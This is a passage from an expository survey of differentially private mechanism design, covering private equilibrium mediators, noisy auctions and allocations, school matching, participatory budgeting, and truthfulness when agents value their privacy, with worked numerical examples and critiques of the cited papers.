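To make the simulation private, the mediator adds Laplace noise to each player's estimated loss from each action in every round. If Alice's type changes, her simulated player may behave completely differently, but in a λ-large game this directly changes another player's loss in each round by at most λ. It can also affect later rounds through what the other players learn, but they learn only from the noisy losses, so the noise helps mask this effect too.

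With n agents, k actions and T rounds, there are about nkT noisy numbers to protect. If the mediator added up their ε's, the noise on each would have to be proportional to nkT. A sharper theorem allows noise proportional to only the square root of nkT, in return for a small δ. Much of the noise also averages out over the rounds. For a fixed number of actions and λ proportional to 1/n, the mediator finds an equilibrium with an error of about 1/(ε√n). If ε is proportional to n^(−1/4), the possible gain from misbehaving shrinks at the same rate as in the traffic game, n^(−1/4).

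The bound also grows with a power of k. This is a serious drawback in traffic, where the number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of roads. A second algorithm has a bound that depends only on the logarithms of k and the number of types, but it takes exponential time.

### How accurate can a private equilibrium be?

Even in a large game, a well-designed mediator can't always make good behaviour exactly optimal. Kearns and colleagues give an example that resembles a celebrity avoiding a photographer. One player gets 1 for going to her favourite of two places, minus a small amount s if a second player goes there too, and the second player earns s by following her. In the only equilibrium, she goes to her favourite place and he follows. If a weak mediator suggests this equilibrium, she has a reason to lie about her favourite, because the lie sends him to the wrong place and gains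 her s, which may be tiny in a large game but isn't zero.

They also prove a limit on accuracy. If ε stays below a constant and δ tends to zero, no jointly private algorithm that works for every large game with two actions can have an error much smaller than

1/√(n log n).

The proof uses an equilibrium algorithm to answer questions about a secret database. Suppose each of n patients has a secret bit, 0 or 1. The proof makes each patient a player whose bit determines which action she prefers. For each question of the form "what fraction of this group has a 1?", it adds about log n players whose payoffs depend on that fraction and whose equilibrium actions together encode the answer. An η-approximate equilibrium then answers all the questions to within 36η. Earlier work by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, later strengthened by others, showed that answers to many such questions can't be both very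 accurate and private, because an attacker could use them to reconstruct most of the database.

For a fixed ε, the noisy learning algorithm's error of about 1/√n therefore shrinks with n nearly as fast as possible. Its bound on the gain from misbehaving shrinks more slowly, at n^(−1/4), because ε must also tend to zero. Kearns and colleagues conclude that building a mediator with much more exact equilibria would require additional assumptions about the game or different techniques.

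### Games that depend on a few totals

Cummings and colleagues take the first of these options. In their aggregative games, a player's payoff depends on her own action and on d totals, each the sum of contributions from all players. In traffic, the totals are the number of cars on each road, and in a stock market they could be the number of buyers minus the number of sellers for each stock. Aggregative games also include those in which payoffs depend on how many people choose each action but not on who chooses it.

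With a single total, the problem is to find a value that stays the same when everyone responds to it. In the weekend game with 501 mountain types and 500 beach types, suppose everyone expects a share p of the people to be at the beach. If p is below a third, everyone prefers the mountains, and if it is above two thirds, everyone prefers the beach. In between, people go to their favourite places, which puts about half of them at the beach. The values that stay the same are therefore 0, about one half, and 1.

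Sometimes no split of the population puts everyone where they want to be. Suppose everyone wants to go to the beach if less than half the population is there and to the mountains otherwise. The mediator can start with all n people at the beach and move them to the mountains one at a time. Each move lowers the share at the beach by 1/n, so at some point the share is within 1/n of a half. If payoffs change smoothly with the share, everyone is then nearly indifferent, and this split is an approximate equilibrium.

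The mediator searches privately by testing one candidate after another with noise and revealing only the first that passes. The sparse vector mechanism limits the privacy loss from failed tests, so the noise grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With one total and λ proportional to 1/n, the error is about 1/(nε), and choosing ε near n^(−1/2) makes the possible gain from misbehaving shrink at the same rate. This is much faster than the n^(−1/4) rate for general games. It doesn't conflict with the lower bound, which relies on games where different players care about many different groups.

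For d totals, the mediator tests combinations of values on a grid and then solves a linear programme to assign actions to players. The possible gain is about √d/n^(1/3), and the running time grows exponentially with d. If the designer specifies a cost that adds up over the players' actions, the mediator can also find an approximate equilibrium whose cost is close to the lowest available.

Cummings and colleagues apply the method to a market maker who sets prices for d securities. Each price rises from 0 to 1 as the number of buyers minus the number of sellers goes from −w/2 to w/2. A larger w reduces the influence of each trader, who can move a price by only 1/w, but it also raises the market maker's maximum loss, which is w/16 per security. If w grows slightly faster than √n, both the traders' gain from misbehaving and the market maker's loss per trader tend to zero.

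### Steering drivers towards a better equilibrium

Selecting the best equilibrium may not help much if every equilibrium is bad. Suppose a long road always takes 60 minutes and a bridge takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. In equilibrium, almost everyone takes the bridge, and the trip takes an hour. If half of them took the long road, the average trip would take 45 minutes. A toll worth 30 minutes on the bridge makes this split an equilibrium, because the 30-minute bridge trip plus the toll is then equivalent to 60 minutes on the long road.

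The right tolls depend on how many people want to travel, and the mediator has to learn this from their reports. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators*, describe two ways a driver could profit from a false report. The report might lower the tolls on the roads she plans to use or send other drivers elsewhere. The paper's mediator makes the routes jointly private and limits each report's effect on the tolls. The tolls need ordinary differential privacy because Alice pays the same tolls as everyone else.

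With n drivers and road costs as high as n, the mediator keeps the average journey cost within about m · n^(4/5) of the lowest possible, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the lowest average cost grows in proportion to n, the relative loss shrinks as n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many drivers.

### Without a trusted mediator

All of these mediators learn everyone's reported type and send each player her advice in private. If players don't trust anyone with that role, they can try to find an equilibrium by exchanging messages. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *Differentially Private Equilibrium Finding in Polymatrix Games*, study networks in which each player plays a two-person game with each neighbour, as traders do with their regular partners. Their aim is to keep payoffs secret from an eavesdropper, not to make players honest.

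If the eavesdropper can read every channel, no algorithm can make both ε and the error in the equilibrium tend to zero as the network grows. The difficulty resembles that of giving personal routes under ordinary privacy, because the eavesdropper also sees the messages of the players whose payoffs are secret. If he can read only a limited number of channels, both ε and the error can tend to zero. In a sparse network, a change in one pair's payoffs takes many rounds to reach distant players, and in a dense one, each neighbour accounts for only a small part of a player's payoff. This result also depends on measuring error by how much a player could gain by deviating. If error is instead the distance from the players' strategies to the nearest equilibrium, ε and the error again cannot both tend to zero.

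### Do weak mediators exist for every large game?

Strong mediators exist for all large games, but weak mediators are known only for congestion games and aggregative games. In 2015, Kearns and colleagues left open whether weak mediators exist for all large games. Cummings and colleagues called this the most interesting open question in this line of work, and no later paper appears to have settled it.

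A jointly private algorithm that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in every large game would be enough. Such an algorithm is unlikely to be fast, because finding Nash equilibria is computationally hard in general, even without privacy. Nobody has shown that even a slow one exists. The lower bound limits only how accurate the equilibrium can be, so it doesn't rule out such an algorithm. Cummings and colleagues add that a weak mediator need not use differential privacy and could even be deterministic, although they know of no other method that works for such a wide range of games.

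## Can goods, places and public budgets be allocated this way?

Mediators only give advice, but similar tools can allocate limited goods and school places. What each person receives must again depend heavily on her own report, so these mechanisms rely on joint differential privacy. The billboard signal is a list of prices or admission scores. Allocating a public budget requires only ordinary differential privacy, because everyone shares one outcome.

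### An auction with noisy prices

In *Private Matchings and Allocations* (2013), Hsu, Huang and colleagues consider n buyers and k types of good, with s identical copies of each type. Each buyer wants at most one item and has a value between 0 and 1 for each type. The aim is to assign the items to maximize the total value.

The method starts from an ascending auction that Kelso and Crawford published in 1982. All prices begin at zero, and buyers without an item take turns bidding on the type of item whose value to them most exceeds its price. Each type has s copies, held by its s most recent bidders, so a buyer loses her copy after s further bids on that type and may then bid again. After every s bids on a type, its price rises by a small step.

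Suppose a summer camp has 100 places in July and 100 in August, and 150 families apply. All of them value July at 0.9. Fifty flexible families value August at 0.8, and the other 100 value it at 0.2. Everyone bids on July first, and its price climbs in steps of 0.1. At any price above 0.1, a flexible family that loses its July place prefers August, which is free, while the other 100 families keep bidding on July and end up with its places.

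A buyer can work out which item she holds from her own values and the history of bid counts, so by the billboard lemma the auction is jointly private if the counts are differentially private. Hsu and colleagues keep the counts with the same binary counter that the traffic mediator uses. Because a noisy count can lead too many buyers to think they hold a copy, the auction reserves a few copies of each type for the extra buyers. If no count is ever wrong by more than c, reserving 2c + 1 copies of each type is enough.

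A buyer who bids many times affects many counts, and hiding her takes more noise. Hsu and colleagues therefore stop the auction when only a small share ρ of the buyers still want to bid. With price steps of size α, no buyer bids more than 8/(αρ) times, however many types of good there are. The error c is then proportional to 1/(αρε), apart from logarithms. To keep the total loss of value below αn, they reduce both the price step and ρ to α/3, which makes c proportional to 1/(α²ε). The reserve must also be at most a share of about α of the supply, so the number of copies of each type must be at least of order

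1/(α³ε),

times logarithms of the number of buyers and types. Halving the loss takes eight times as many copies. The constants are enormous. For a million buyers, ten types, ε = 1, α = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula in the proof requires about 100 billion copies of each type, although a million would be enough to give every buyer her favourite.

Nobody pays the prices, which only coordinate the buyers. A flexible family can therefore get July, which it likes slightly better, by claiming that August is worthless. This lie barely changes the noisy counts, so joint privacy doesn't prevent it. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm gives up some incentive properties to achieve high total value. If families did pay, a family satisfied at the end of the auction would be within one price step of its best purchase, and privacy would limit what it could gain by shifting the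 prices. Families still bidding when the auction stopped would not have this guarantee.

The method extends to buyers who want several items, as long as a higher price for one good never makes a buyer want less of another. This condition fails for goods that are used together, such as left and right shoes, and there may then be no market-clearing prices for the auction to find.

### Why scarce goods defeat the method

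Suppose Ann wants one of two goods, and there are s copies of each. Another s buyers all want the first good but value it very little. An efficient mechanism serves Ann first. If she wants the first good, one of the other buyers goes without, and if she wants the second, they all get a copy. The other buyers can therefore compare results to learn which good she reported, which violates joint privacy.

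A private mechanism has to blur this difference, for example by sometimes leaving a copy unsold or turning Ann away. Hsu and colleagues combine many such groups of buyers, each with one bit of a database as its secret, and prove that no jointly private mechanism can keep the loss below αn unless s is at least of order 1/√α. If the supply of each good stays fixed as the market grows, the share of value lost also stays fixed.

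Scarcity also makes prices reveal what buyers want. Suppose there is one copy of each good, and two buyers value the same one at 1. Its price has to be above about a half to discourage one of them, so anyone who sees the price learns which good they want. A designer whose only goal is honest reporting and who can charge money doesn't need privacy here, because VCG payments make honesty an exactly dominant strategy at any level of supply.

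### Bundles of resources

*Near Optimal Jointly Private Packing Algorithms via Dual Multiplicative Weight Update* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) studies packing problems, in which agents need bundles of m limited resources. For example, a research group might need some hours on a microscope and some on a computer cluster. In each round of the algorithm, every simulated agent picks the bundle with the highest value minus price. The algorithm adds noise to the demand for each resource, then raises or lowers its price in proportion to the excess or shortfall. After many rounds, each agent gets the average of her choices, which may be a fraction of a bundle.

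The total value is then within about αn of the best possible if the supply of each resource is at least of order √m/(αε), ignoring logarithms. An earlier method by Hsu, Huang, Roth and Wu needed about m/(αε) on average and could hand out slightly more than the supply. With 100 resources, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, these formulas give 1,000 units of each resource for the earlier method and 100 for the new one, but the logarithms and constants in the new proof multiply the 100 by several thousand. Huang and Zhu also prove that no jointly private algorithm can work with a much smaller supply. In their proof, one group of agents uses up resources according to a secret database, and a second group gets what is left. An accurate allocation would let the second group answer more questions about the database than joint privacy allows.

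A faster version of the algorithm deals with each agent once, in random order. The agent takes her best bundle at the current prices and pays for it. The algorithm then raises the price of any resource for which her noisy demand exceeds an equal share. This version is exactly truthful because an agent's own report cannot affect the prices she faces, which depend only on the agents before her. The auction that splits buyers into random halves is truthful for the same reason, and neither needs privacy to be truthful. The noise only keeps later agents from learning what earlier ones bought. The faster version needs a much larger supply, of order √(mn)/(αε), or 100,000 units of each resource in the example with a million agents.

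### School places

School places differ from goods because schools have preferences too. A matching of students to schools is stable if no student and school would both prefer each other to what they have, where a school prefers filling a seat to leaving it empty. Gale and Shapley showed in 1962 how to find a stable matching by deferred acceptance. Schools offer places to their favourite students, students keep their best offer so far, and schools with free places make further offers. The result is school-optimal, meaning every school likes it at least as well as any other stable matching.

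Students can gain by lying to this procedure, even in a large market. Suppose North and South have 500 places each, 500 students prefer North and 500 prefer South. Each school ranks the students who prefer the other school above those who prefer it. The school-optimal matching gives all 1,000 students their second choice. Cara is at South, prefers North, and is last on North's list. If she claims she would rather have no place than go to South, South offers her place to a student at North, who accepts. North offers the empty place to a student at South, and the chain continues until every student, including Cara, has moved to their favourite school.

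*Approximately Stable, School Optimal, and Student-Truthful Many-to-One Matchings (via Differential Privacy)* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2014) uses an example of this kind to show that no private mechanism can always find an exactly stable matching. The paper's mechanism leaves a few seats empty. Each school starts with an admission score so high that nobody qualifies, and lowers it one point at a time while it has room. Each simulated student joins her favourite school among those that would admit her, and switches when a better one opens up. Noisy counters track enrolment, and each school holds back enough seats to cover the counters' error. When the process ends, the final admission scores serve as the billboard.

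A student's scores come from the schools or an entrance exam, so she reports only her ranking of schools. Once the admission scores are fixed, an honest ranking gets her the best school that would take her, so a lie can help only by changing them. If the admission scores are (ε, δ)-differentially private, she gains at most ε + δ by lying, whatever the others report. This holds for any utilities between 0 and 1 that agree with her true ranking.

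The schools lose little. The noisy procedure makes the same offers as ordinary deferred acceptance but stops early. A school may therefore enrol fewer students than in the school-optimal matching, but it prefers every student it gains to every student it loses. To leave at most a share α of its seats empty, each school needs a capacity of order

√m/(αε),

times logarithms, where m is the number of schools. The square root arises because a student can join and leave each school at most once, so her report can affect the counts of all m schools. If students list at most k schools, √k replaces √m.

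If the number of schools quadruples, the condition therefore requires each school to be twice as large. But the condition is of little use at the scale of real school districts. With 25 schools, 10,000 students, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and 5% of seats empty, the formula in the proof requires more than ten billion seats per school.

The classical alternative is to let students propose. Honesty is then exactly dominant for every student in a market of any size, and the matching is exactly stable, but it is the stable matching that schools like least. The private mechanism is useful to a designer who wants students to be honest and also wants the stable matching that schools like most. It gives schools no incentive to be honest. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no stable mechanism can make honesty dominant for both sides.

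Earlier work on large matching markets typically assumes that participants on one side have short, randomly drawn preference lists, and concludes that only a vanishing share of participants can gain much from lying. Azevedo and Budish's standard covers everyone, but Kannan and colleagues point out that it needs many more students than possible types. With 25 schools, there are about 10²⁵ possible rankings. The private mechanism covers every student and every pattern of preferences, but it needs very large schools.

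### Sharing out a public budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. In *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016) look for a budget in the core, meaning that no group of voters could take its proportional share of the money and spend it in a way that all its members prefer. If 60% of voters care only about a cycle path and 40% only about a swimming pool, a budget in the core gives 60% of the money to the path and 40% to the pool, while a majority vote would give everything to the path.

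When each voter's utility is a weighted sum of the amounts that projects receive, the budget that maximises Nash welfare, the sum of the logarithms of everyone's utilities, is in the core. In the example, 0.6 · ln x + 0.4 · ln(1 − x) is largest at x = 0.6.

Voters can manipulate this rule by free-riding. Suppose Fay gives the path a weight of 1/3 and the pool 2/3, and everyone else cares only about the path. If she is honest, the path gets all the money and her utility is 1/3. If she claims to care only about the pool, it gets a share 1/n of the money and she gains 1/(3n), which shrinks as the number of voters, n, grows. But suppose instead that Gus has the opposite weights, 2/3 for the path and 1/3 for the pool, and all the others are indifferent. Honest reports then split the money equally, which gives Fay a utility of 1/2. If she claims to care only about the pool, it gets everything and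 her utility rises to 2/3, however many indifferent voters there are. The rule is still strategy-proof in the large, because random voters would almost never be so evenly indifferent.

Fain and colleagues use the exponential mechanism to protect against such cases. They score a budget x by how close it comes to passing a test that the best budget passes, which is that the ratios Uᵢ(y)/Uᵢ(x) sum to at most n for every rival budget y. Here Uᵢ is voter i's utility and n is the number of voters. They can't use Nash welfare as the score because the logarithm of one voter's utility can fall without limit as the utility approaches zero. They give every project at least a share 1/√n of the money, so that no voter's ratio can exceed √n. They then divide the sum by √n, so one report changes the score by at most 1.

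With k projects and n voters, the randomly drawn budget is within order k · ln n/(ε√n) of the core in utility, with probability at least 1 − 1/n. For ten projects and ε = 0.1, the explicit bound falls below 1, the highest possible utility, only with about 13 million voters. At this ε, a voter can gain up to 0.22 in utility by lying in the paper's version of the mechanism.

### Finding the budget by noisy averaging

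For a fixed number of projects, the bound on this error shrinks as the number of voters, n, grows. Kananian and colleagues object that the error may grow with n, which can happen if the number of projects grows almost as fast as √n. Their own algorithm maximises Nash welfare directly, which also avoids the difficulty of drawing a whole budget at random.

The algorithm gives each voter a personal draft of the budget and keeps one shared draft. Each round has three steps:

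1. For each voter, it finds the personal draft that maximises the logarithm of her utility, minus a penalty for distance from the shared draft and an adjustment based on past disagreement.
2. It averages all the personal drafts, adds normally distributed noise and subtracts the previous round's noise. The result is the new shared draft.
3. It updates each voter's adjustment according to how far her draft still is from the shared one.

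The adjustments bring the personal drafts closer together over many rounds. At the end, the algorithm averages the shared drafts and moves the result to the nearest budget within the spending limits. Without noise, this is the alternating direction method of multipliers, a standard optimisation method.

One voter can move the average of the personal drafts by at most √2/n, and Kananian and colleagues set the noise to hide a change of that size in every round. But a voter's report also affects her adjustment, and the old noise that the algorithm subtracts is, up to a constant factor, the sum of all voters' adjustments. Their privacy proof doesn't account for this second influence, so the true ε may be larger than the stated one unless the adjustments stay small.

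The fairness guarantee holds for smooth, increasing utilities with diminishing returns, when the number of projects m grows more slowly than √n and the number of rounds grows in proportion to n. Kananian and colleagues let ε shrink like 1/ln n and δ like 1/√n, so the possible gain from lying also tends to zero. Under their definition of the core, a breakaway group keeps the whole budget but counts only its proportional share of the resulting utility. The budget misses the core by two errors, one proportional to the square root of m · ln(1/δ)/(nε²) and the other to the fourth root of the same quantity. With 100 projects, 100,000 voters, ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.001, these are 0.28 and 0.53 before any constants, so the guarantee is weak for a city of that size.

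### Twelve elections

The algorithm did much better in tests on real votes. Kananian and colleagues used data from 12 participatory-budgeting elections in Wrocław, Warsaw, Katowice and Gdańsk, with between 10,711 and 95,899 voters and between 13 and 134 projects. They measured a voter's utility by the share of the budget that went to projects she had approved, and allowed the city to fund part of a project. They ran the algorithm 50 times on each election and compared the average result with the core budget.

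Total utility stayed within 3% of the core's in every election. Kananian and colleagues also reported a tiny distance between the two budgets, but they had divided it by the number of projects. Without that division, the distance corresponds to up to about 2.4% of the money going to different projects.

The voters who did worst under the core sometimes lost much more. In the 2020 election in Warsaw's Praga Południe district, the worst-off voter got 1.6% of her highest possible utility under the core budget and about 0.1% under the noisy one. Her share still satisfied proportionality, which requires only 1/n.

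Cities usually fund whole projects, so they would have to round the budget. Rounding doesn't weaken the limit on what people can gain by lying, because anything computed from a private result is equally private, but it can undo the budget's fairness. Fain and colleagues had earlier computed core budgets without noise for seven real elections. After rounding, these funded almost the same projects as choosing those with the most votes per dollar.

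Kananian and colleagues report that ε was about 0.3 and δ about 0.001. Their formula, ε = 1.5/log n, gives 0.3 only with base-10 logarithms. With the natural logarithms specified in the paper, ε is between 0.13 and 0.16. Even if the privacy proof holds, an ε of 0.3 is a weak limit on lying, because it lets a voter whose utility can range from 0 to 1 gain up to about 0.15. In the example with Fay, Gus and the indifferent voters, Fay's utility ranges only from 1/3 to 2/3, and without noise she could gain 0.17 by lying. She could still gain about 0.04 with an ε of 0.3, and about 0.02 with an ε of 0.15.

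In an ordinary election of this size, one voter may gain almost nothing by lying, even without noise. When Fay free-rides on 60,000 voters who all want the cycle path, she gains about 0.000006. The main experiments measured fairness and total utility, and did not test how much a voter could gain by lying, with or without the noise.

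## Do agents still report truthfully when they value their privacy?

In the mechanisms described so far, agents cared about prices, routes, school places and budgets, but not about what others could learn from their reports. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* treats concern for privacy as a second reason to misreport. For example, a company bidding for a licence may not want its competitors to learn how much it values the licence.

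Agents who value their privacy suffer a loss when their data is used, separate from the outcome. Since lying often worsens the outcome for the liar only slightly or not at all, even a small loss of this kind may lead them to lie.

### A hospital and a published map

Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, shows that agents who value their privacy can have reason to misreport even when a mechanism is exactly truthful and differentially private. Suppose a city wants to build one hospital on a road. It rounds each resident's home to one of about √n marks, counts the residents at each mark, adds noise to the counts and builds at the median of the noisy counts. It also adds a fixed number of imaginary residents at every mark so that no count falls below zero. For any particular draw of the noise, this is the same as adding some extra residents. The median rule is truthful whoever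 the other residents are, so the noisy version is too.

Suppose the city also publishes the noisy counts for other agencies to use. The counts are differentially private and the hospital's location is the same as before, so residents who care only about travel still have no reason to lie.

Ivy also cares about her privacy. She lives at the eastern end of the road, and the other million residents live at the western end. With a privacy parameter of 0.2, Xiao's bound on the average extra travel that a lie could cause her is less than 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ of the road's length. But reporting honestly raises the count at her own mark. Xiao assumes that this makes her worse off by an amount at least proportional to ε, and that she loses no privacy if her report doesn't depend on where she lives. Unless she places almost no value on privacy, she does better to claim that she lives at the western end.

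The city's mistake was to publish more than it needed for its decision. Xiao proves a similar result for any published summary that can be used to answer a rich class of counting questions accurately. For any dataset, there is a similar dataset for which the summary imposes a substantial privacy cost on at least one person.

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, criticise measures of privacy that depend on the agent's own strategy. In their example, Alice asks Bob whether he wants his sandwich on rye or wholewheat, and Bob doesn't want her to know which he likes. If he tosses a coin, his answer contains no information about his taste, so he loses no privacy by such a measure. But if Alice thinks both tastes equally likely and can't see the coin, she expects each answer half the time whether he tosses it or answers honestly, so she draws the same conclusions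 either way. This objection weakens Xiao's argument but doesn't defeat it, because Ivy may still prefer that people think she lives at the western end.

### How large is a privacy cost?

In *Selling Privacy at Auction*, Ghosh and Roth (2010) use the simplest model, in which a person who values her privacy at v loses v · ε when an ε-private mechanism uses her data. They justify this by taking v to be the utility she expects from all future events, since ε-privacy limits how much that expected utility can change. For someone with $30,000 at stake, ε = 0.01 means a loss of at most about $300.

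The actual privacy loss may be much smaller than vε. Suppose a clinic publishes a noisy count of the other patients who have a disease and, only if that count comes out as zero, a noisy version of Ivy's own diagnosis. Her ε has to cover the case in which the clinic publishes her diagnosis, but if hundreds of others have the disease, this almost certainly won't happen. Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky therefore assume only that the loss is at most vε. The designer then can't rely on privacy loss to deter lying, because a liar might not suffer it.

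Chen and colleagues model the effect of privacy separately for each outcome. With the other agents' reports held fixed, x is the largest ratio between the probabilities of outcome o under any two reports Ivy could make. If the mechanism is ε-private, x is at most e^ε. Chen and colleagues assume that Ivy's gain or loss from what o reveals about her is at most F(x), where F can be any function that tends to zero as x tends to 1. They assume this because an observer who sees o and knows the other reports will change the probability he assigns to any of Ivy's possible types by at most a factor of x. Ivy can gain if, for example, the outcome reveals something flattering.

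Any model that measures privacy loss by ε may miss what people object to. Pai and Roth mention the uproar over Facebook's Graph Search, which made it easier to search information that was already public in principle. Graph Search should have done users no harm by the standard of differential privacy.

### An election between two candidates

In the election that Chen and colleagues design, officials count the votes and draw a random whole number r with probability proportional to e^(−ε|r|/2). Candidate A wins if A's lead over B is at least r, and B wins otherwise. The officials publish only the winner. (Chen and colleagues use e^(−ε|r|), but one changed vote moves the lead by two, so their version has a privacy parameter of 2ε.)

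Take a voter who prefers A, and let g be how much more she values a win for A than a win for B. Fix r and everyone else's votes. If voting for B would not change the winner, it makes no difference to her, because her privacy cost depends on the outcome, the mechanism and the other votes, but not on her own vote. If it would change the winner, an honest vote elects A and a false one elects B. The lie then costs her g and improves her privacy by at most 2F(e^ε). She therefore does best to vote honestly whenever

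g ≥ 2F(e^ε).

Suppose g is $20 and F(e^ε) is $100 · ε. The condition holds for ε up to 0.1, however many people vote. At ε = 0.1, the noise overturns a lead of 20 votes nearly 20% of the time and a lead of 100 votes about 0.3% of the time. On average, it leaves fewer than four additional voters with the candidate they didn't want, whether a thousand people vote or ten million. So ε doesn't have to shrink as the population grows, although a designer who also wants the total privacy cost to be a negligible share of welfare can set ε to 1/√n.

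The argument also works in a lopsided election. If A leads by 400 votes, the chance that one vote decides the result is about one in ten billion, so honesty is worth about $0.000000002 to the voter, and she would lie if that reliably saved her even a cent of privacy cost. But lying saves her far less than that. A is almost certain to win however she votes, so A's victory reveals almost nothing about her. A victory for B would reveal more, but it almost never happens. Both the benefit of honesty and the privacy gained by lying are proportional to the chance that her vote matters.

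This would no longer be true if the officials also published a noisy tally, because a lie would then often change what they publish without changing the winner, as in Ivy's situation on the road.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out some harms. If everyone in a precinct supports the same candidate, the result reveals how each person voted, but the model doesn't count this because it treats the other votes as already known. A small change in an observer's beliefs can also have large consequences, such as when a job applicant drops one place in a ranking and isn't hired.

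They extend the method to choices among several options with a noisy version of VCG payments. This version is much more demanding because the published payment information also reveals something about the reports. With two options, values in whole dollars up to $10 and the same F as before, their condition requires an ε of about 0.0001. The noise added to each option's total value then averages about $170,000, which is tolerable for a city of a million people but not for a village.

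### Setting aside those who care most

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky assume less about privacy costs than Chen and colleagues do. An agent in their model might have a privacy cost of vε even when the outcome is nearly certain, so the argument for the lopsided election doesn't apply. They instead reward each honest report directly.

In one example, a publisher wants to know which of its m magazines is the most popular. Each reader names her favourite and privately receives a copy of the magazine she named. The publisher picks the winner with the exponential mechanism and announces it. Suppose a copy of her true favourite is worth at least g more to a reader than a copy of any other magazine. If she lies, she loses at least g and reduces the harm from lost privacy by at most vε, where v measures how much she values privacy. She is therefore honest if v is below g/ε.

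No fixed ε works for readers with arbitrarily high privacy valuations v, so the publisher ignores the votes of those who report a v above some limit. These readers may lie, and their only protection is that the poll is ε-private, including with respect to v. As the number of readers grows, the publisher can lower ε and raise the limit, so a shrinking share of readers exceeds it.

Suppose g is $1 and the publisher sets ε to 1/√n, which makes the limit √n dollars. With a million readers, ε is 0.001 and the limit is $1,000. If 1,000 readers have valuations above the limit and there are ten magazines, there is a 95% probability that the winner is within about 12,400 votes of the true favourite, or 1.2% of the readership. With 10,000 readers, a limit of $100 and 100 readers above it, the gap could be 12% of the readership. If the average valuation is finite, the share of readers with valuations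 above √n dollars falls at least as fast as 1/√n.

For other decisions, Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky use the earlier mixture of a private draw and an occasional blind draw with binding reports. The expected punishment for lying must now outweigh the privacy a lie could protect as well as any gain from changing the outcome.

### Buying medical records

Ghosh and Roth consider a researcher who wants to estimate how many of n patients have an embarrassing condition. The hospital already holds their records, so patients can't misreport their health, but they can overstate how much they value their privacy to be paid more.

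To be within αn/4 of the true number with probability at least two thirds, the researcher must buy at least 1/(αn) units of ε from each of at least (1 − α)n patients. Suppose more than αn patients sold less than that. At least αn/2 of them have the same diagnosis. If the diagnosis changed for αn/2 of these patients, the true number would change by αn/2, but the probability of any estimate would fall by a factor of at most e^(1/2). The estimates that were accurate before would now be wrong, yet their total probability would still be more than one third, which is too high.

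The researcher can therefore treat the problem as an auction in which she buys the same small amount of ε from most of the patients. She buys from the k patients with the lowest valuations, counts those who have the condition, adds half a case for each patient she didn't buy from, and adds Laplace noise of width n − k. This uses each seller's data with ε = 1/(n − k). For a budget B, she chooses the largest k for which the kth-lowest valuation, multiplied by that ε, is at most B/k. She pays every seller the same amount, which is the smaller of B/k and the next-lowest valuation multiplied by ε.

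Suppose 1,000 patients have valuations of $1, $2 and so on up to $1,000, and the budget is $8,100. The researcher buys from 900 patients at ε = 0.01 and pays them $9 each. Her estimate is within about 160 of the true number two times out of three. A seller can't raise her payment by overstating her valuation, and she loses the sale if she overstates it too much. If the patient with a valuation of $950 claims $1, she gets $9 but loses $9.50 worth of privacy. No other truthful auction that pays all sellers the same price for the same ε can be more accurate with this budget.

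This argument holds only if the loss is exactly vε. If the patient who claimed $1 would actually lose only $5, she gains $4 by lying.

### When the price of privacy is itself revealing

Patients with the condition may value their privacy more than others do. Ghosh and Roth give the example of someone whose valuation jumps after a visit to an oncologist. The auction doesn't protect reported valuations or pay people for what those valuations reveal. If valuations could be arbitrarily high, no mechanism that had to do both could pay everyone enough and still be of any use.

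Ghosh and Roth prove that any estimate better than a guess uses at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29, units of ε in total. If every patient valued privacy at $1 million or more per unit of ε, the researcher would have to pay at least about $288,000. Under differential privacy, a total payment that is impossible for one set of reports is impossible for all of them, so she would have to pay that much even if nobody cared about privacy. The same argument works for $1 billion or any larger valuation, so no finite payment is enough.

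The proof assumes that δ is zero and that outsiders see the total payment. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) removes both assumptions. Its proof starts with n healthy patients who are indifferent to privacy. One of them then becomes ill and comes to value her privacy enormously. The mechanism can't pay her more than it would pay an ill patient who is indifferent, because the indifferent patient would then claim to value privacy enormously too. To keep the harm to her within that limited payment, the mechanism must hardly let her data affect the estimate. If she becomes indifferent again but stays ill, the estimate again hardly changes. Repeating these two steps for every patient makes all n ill and indifferent. Each step changes the probability of any result by less than 1/(6n), so all 2n steps change it by less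 than a third. The mechanism therefore can't reliably distinguish a population in which nobody is ill from one in which everybody is.

Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao get around this by assuming that patients have "monotonic" valuations, meaning that they care about only some privacy losses. They take illness to be the sensitive answer and assume that ill patients tend to value their privacy more. An ill patient cares only about how the results would differ if she were healthy and valued her privacy the same or less. A healthy patient cares only about how the results would differ if she were ill and valued her privacy the same or more.

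Their mechanism offers each patient an equal share of the budget, B/n. It pays and counts patients who report a valuation v for which 2εv is at most B/n. It pays the rest nothing, records them as healthy whatever their diagnosis, and then publishes the noisy total. An ill patient with a very high valuation loses no privacy, because the mechanism would also have recorded her as healthy if she had been healthy with any lower valuation. A patient below the limit has no reason to overstate v, since she would lose the B/n payment to avoid a privacy loss of at most 2εv. This argument uses vε only as an upper limit on the privacy loss.

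With 1,000 patients, a budget of $10,000 and ε = 0.01, each patient below the limit gets $10 and the limit is $500. If 40 ill patients are above the limit, the count is 40 too low on average, and the noise adds an error of about 100. Patients above the limit may lie about their valuations, but this does no further harm, because the worst they can do is let the mechanism count their true diagnosis. The researcher still needs a budget large enough to put most ill patients below the limit. Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao prove that no truthful mechanism with finite payments can pay everyone enough and be accurate for all valuations, even monotonic ones. Their assumption that valuations are monotonic also doesn't suit questions where neither answer is clearly more sensitive, such as political views.

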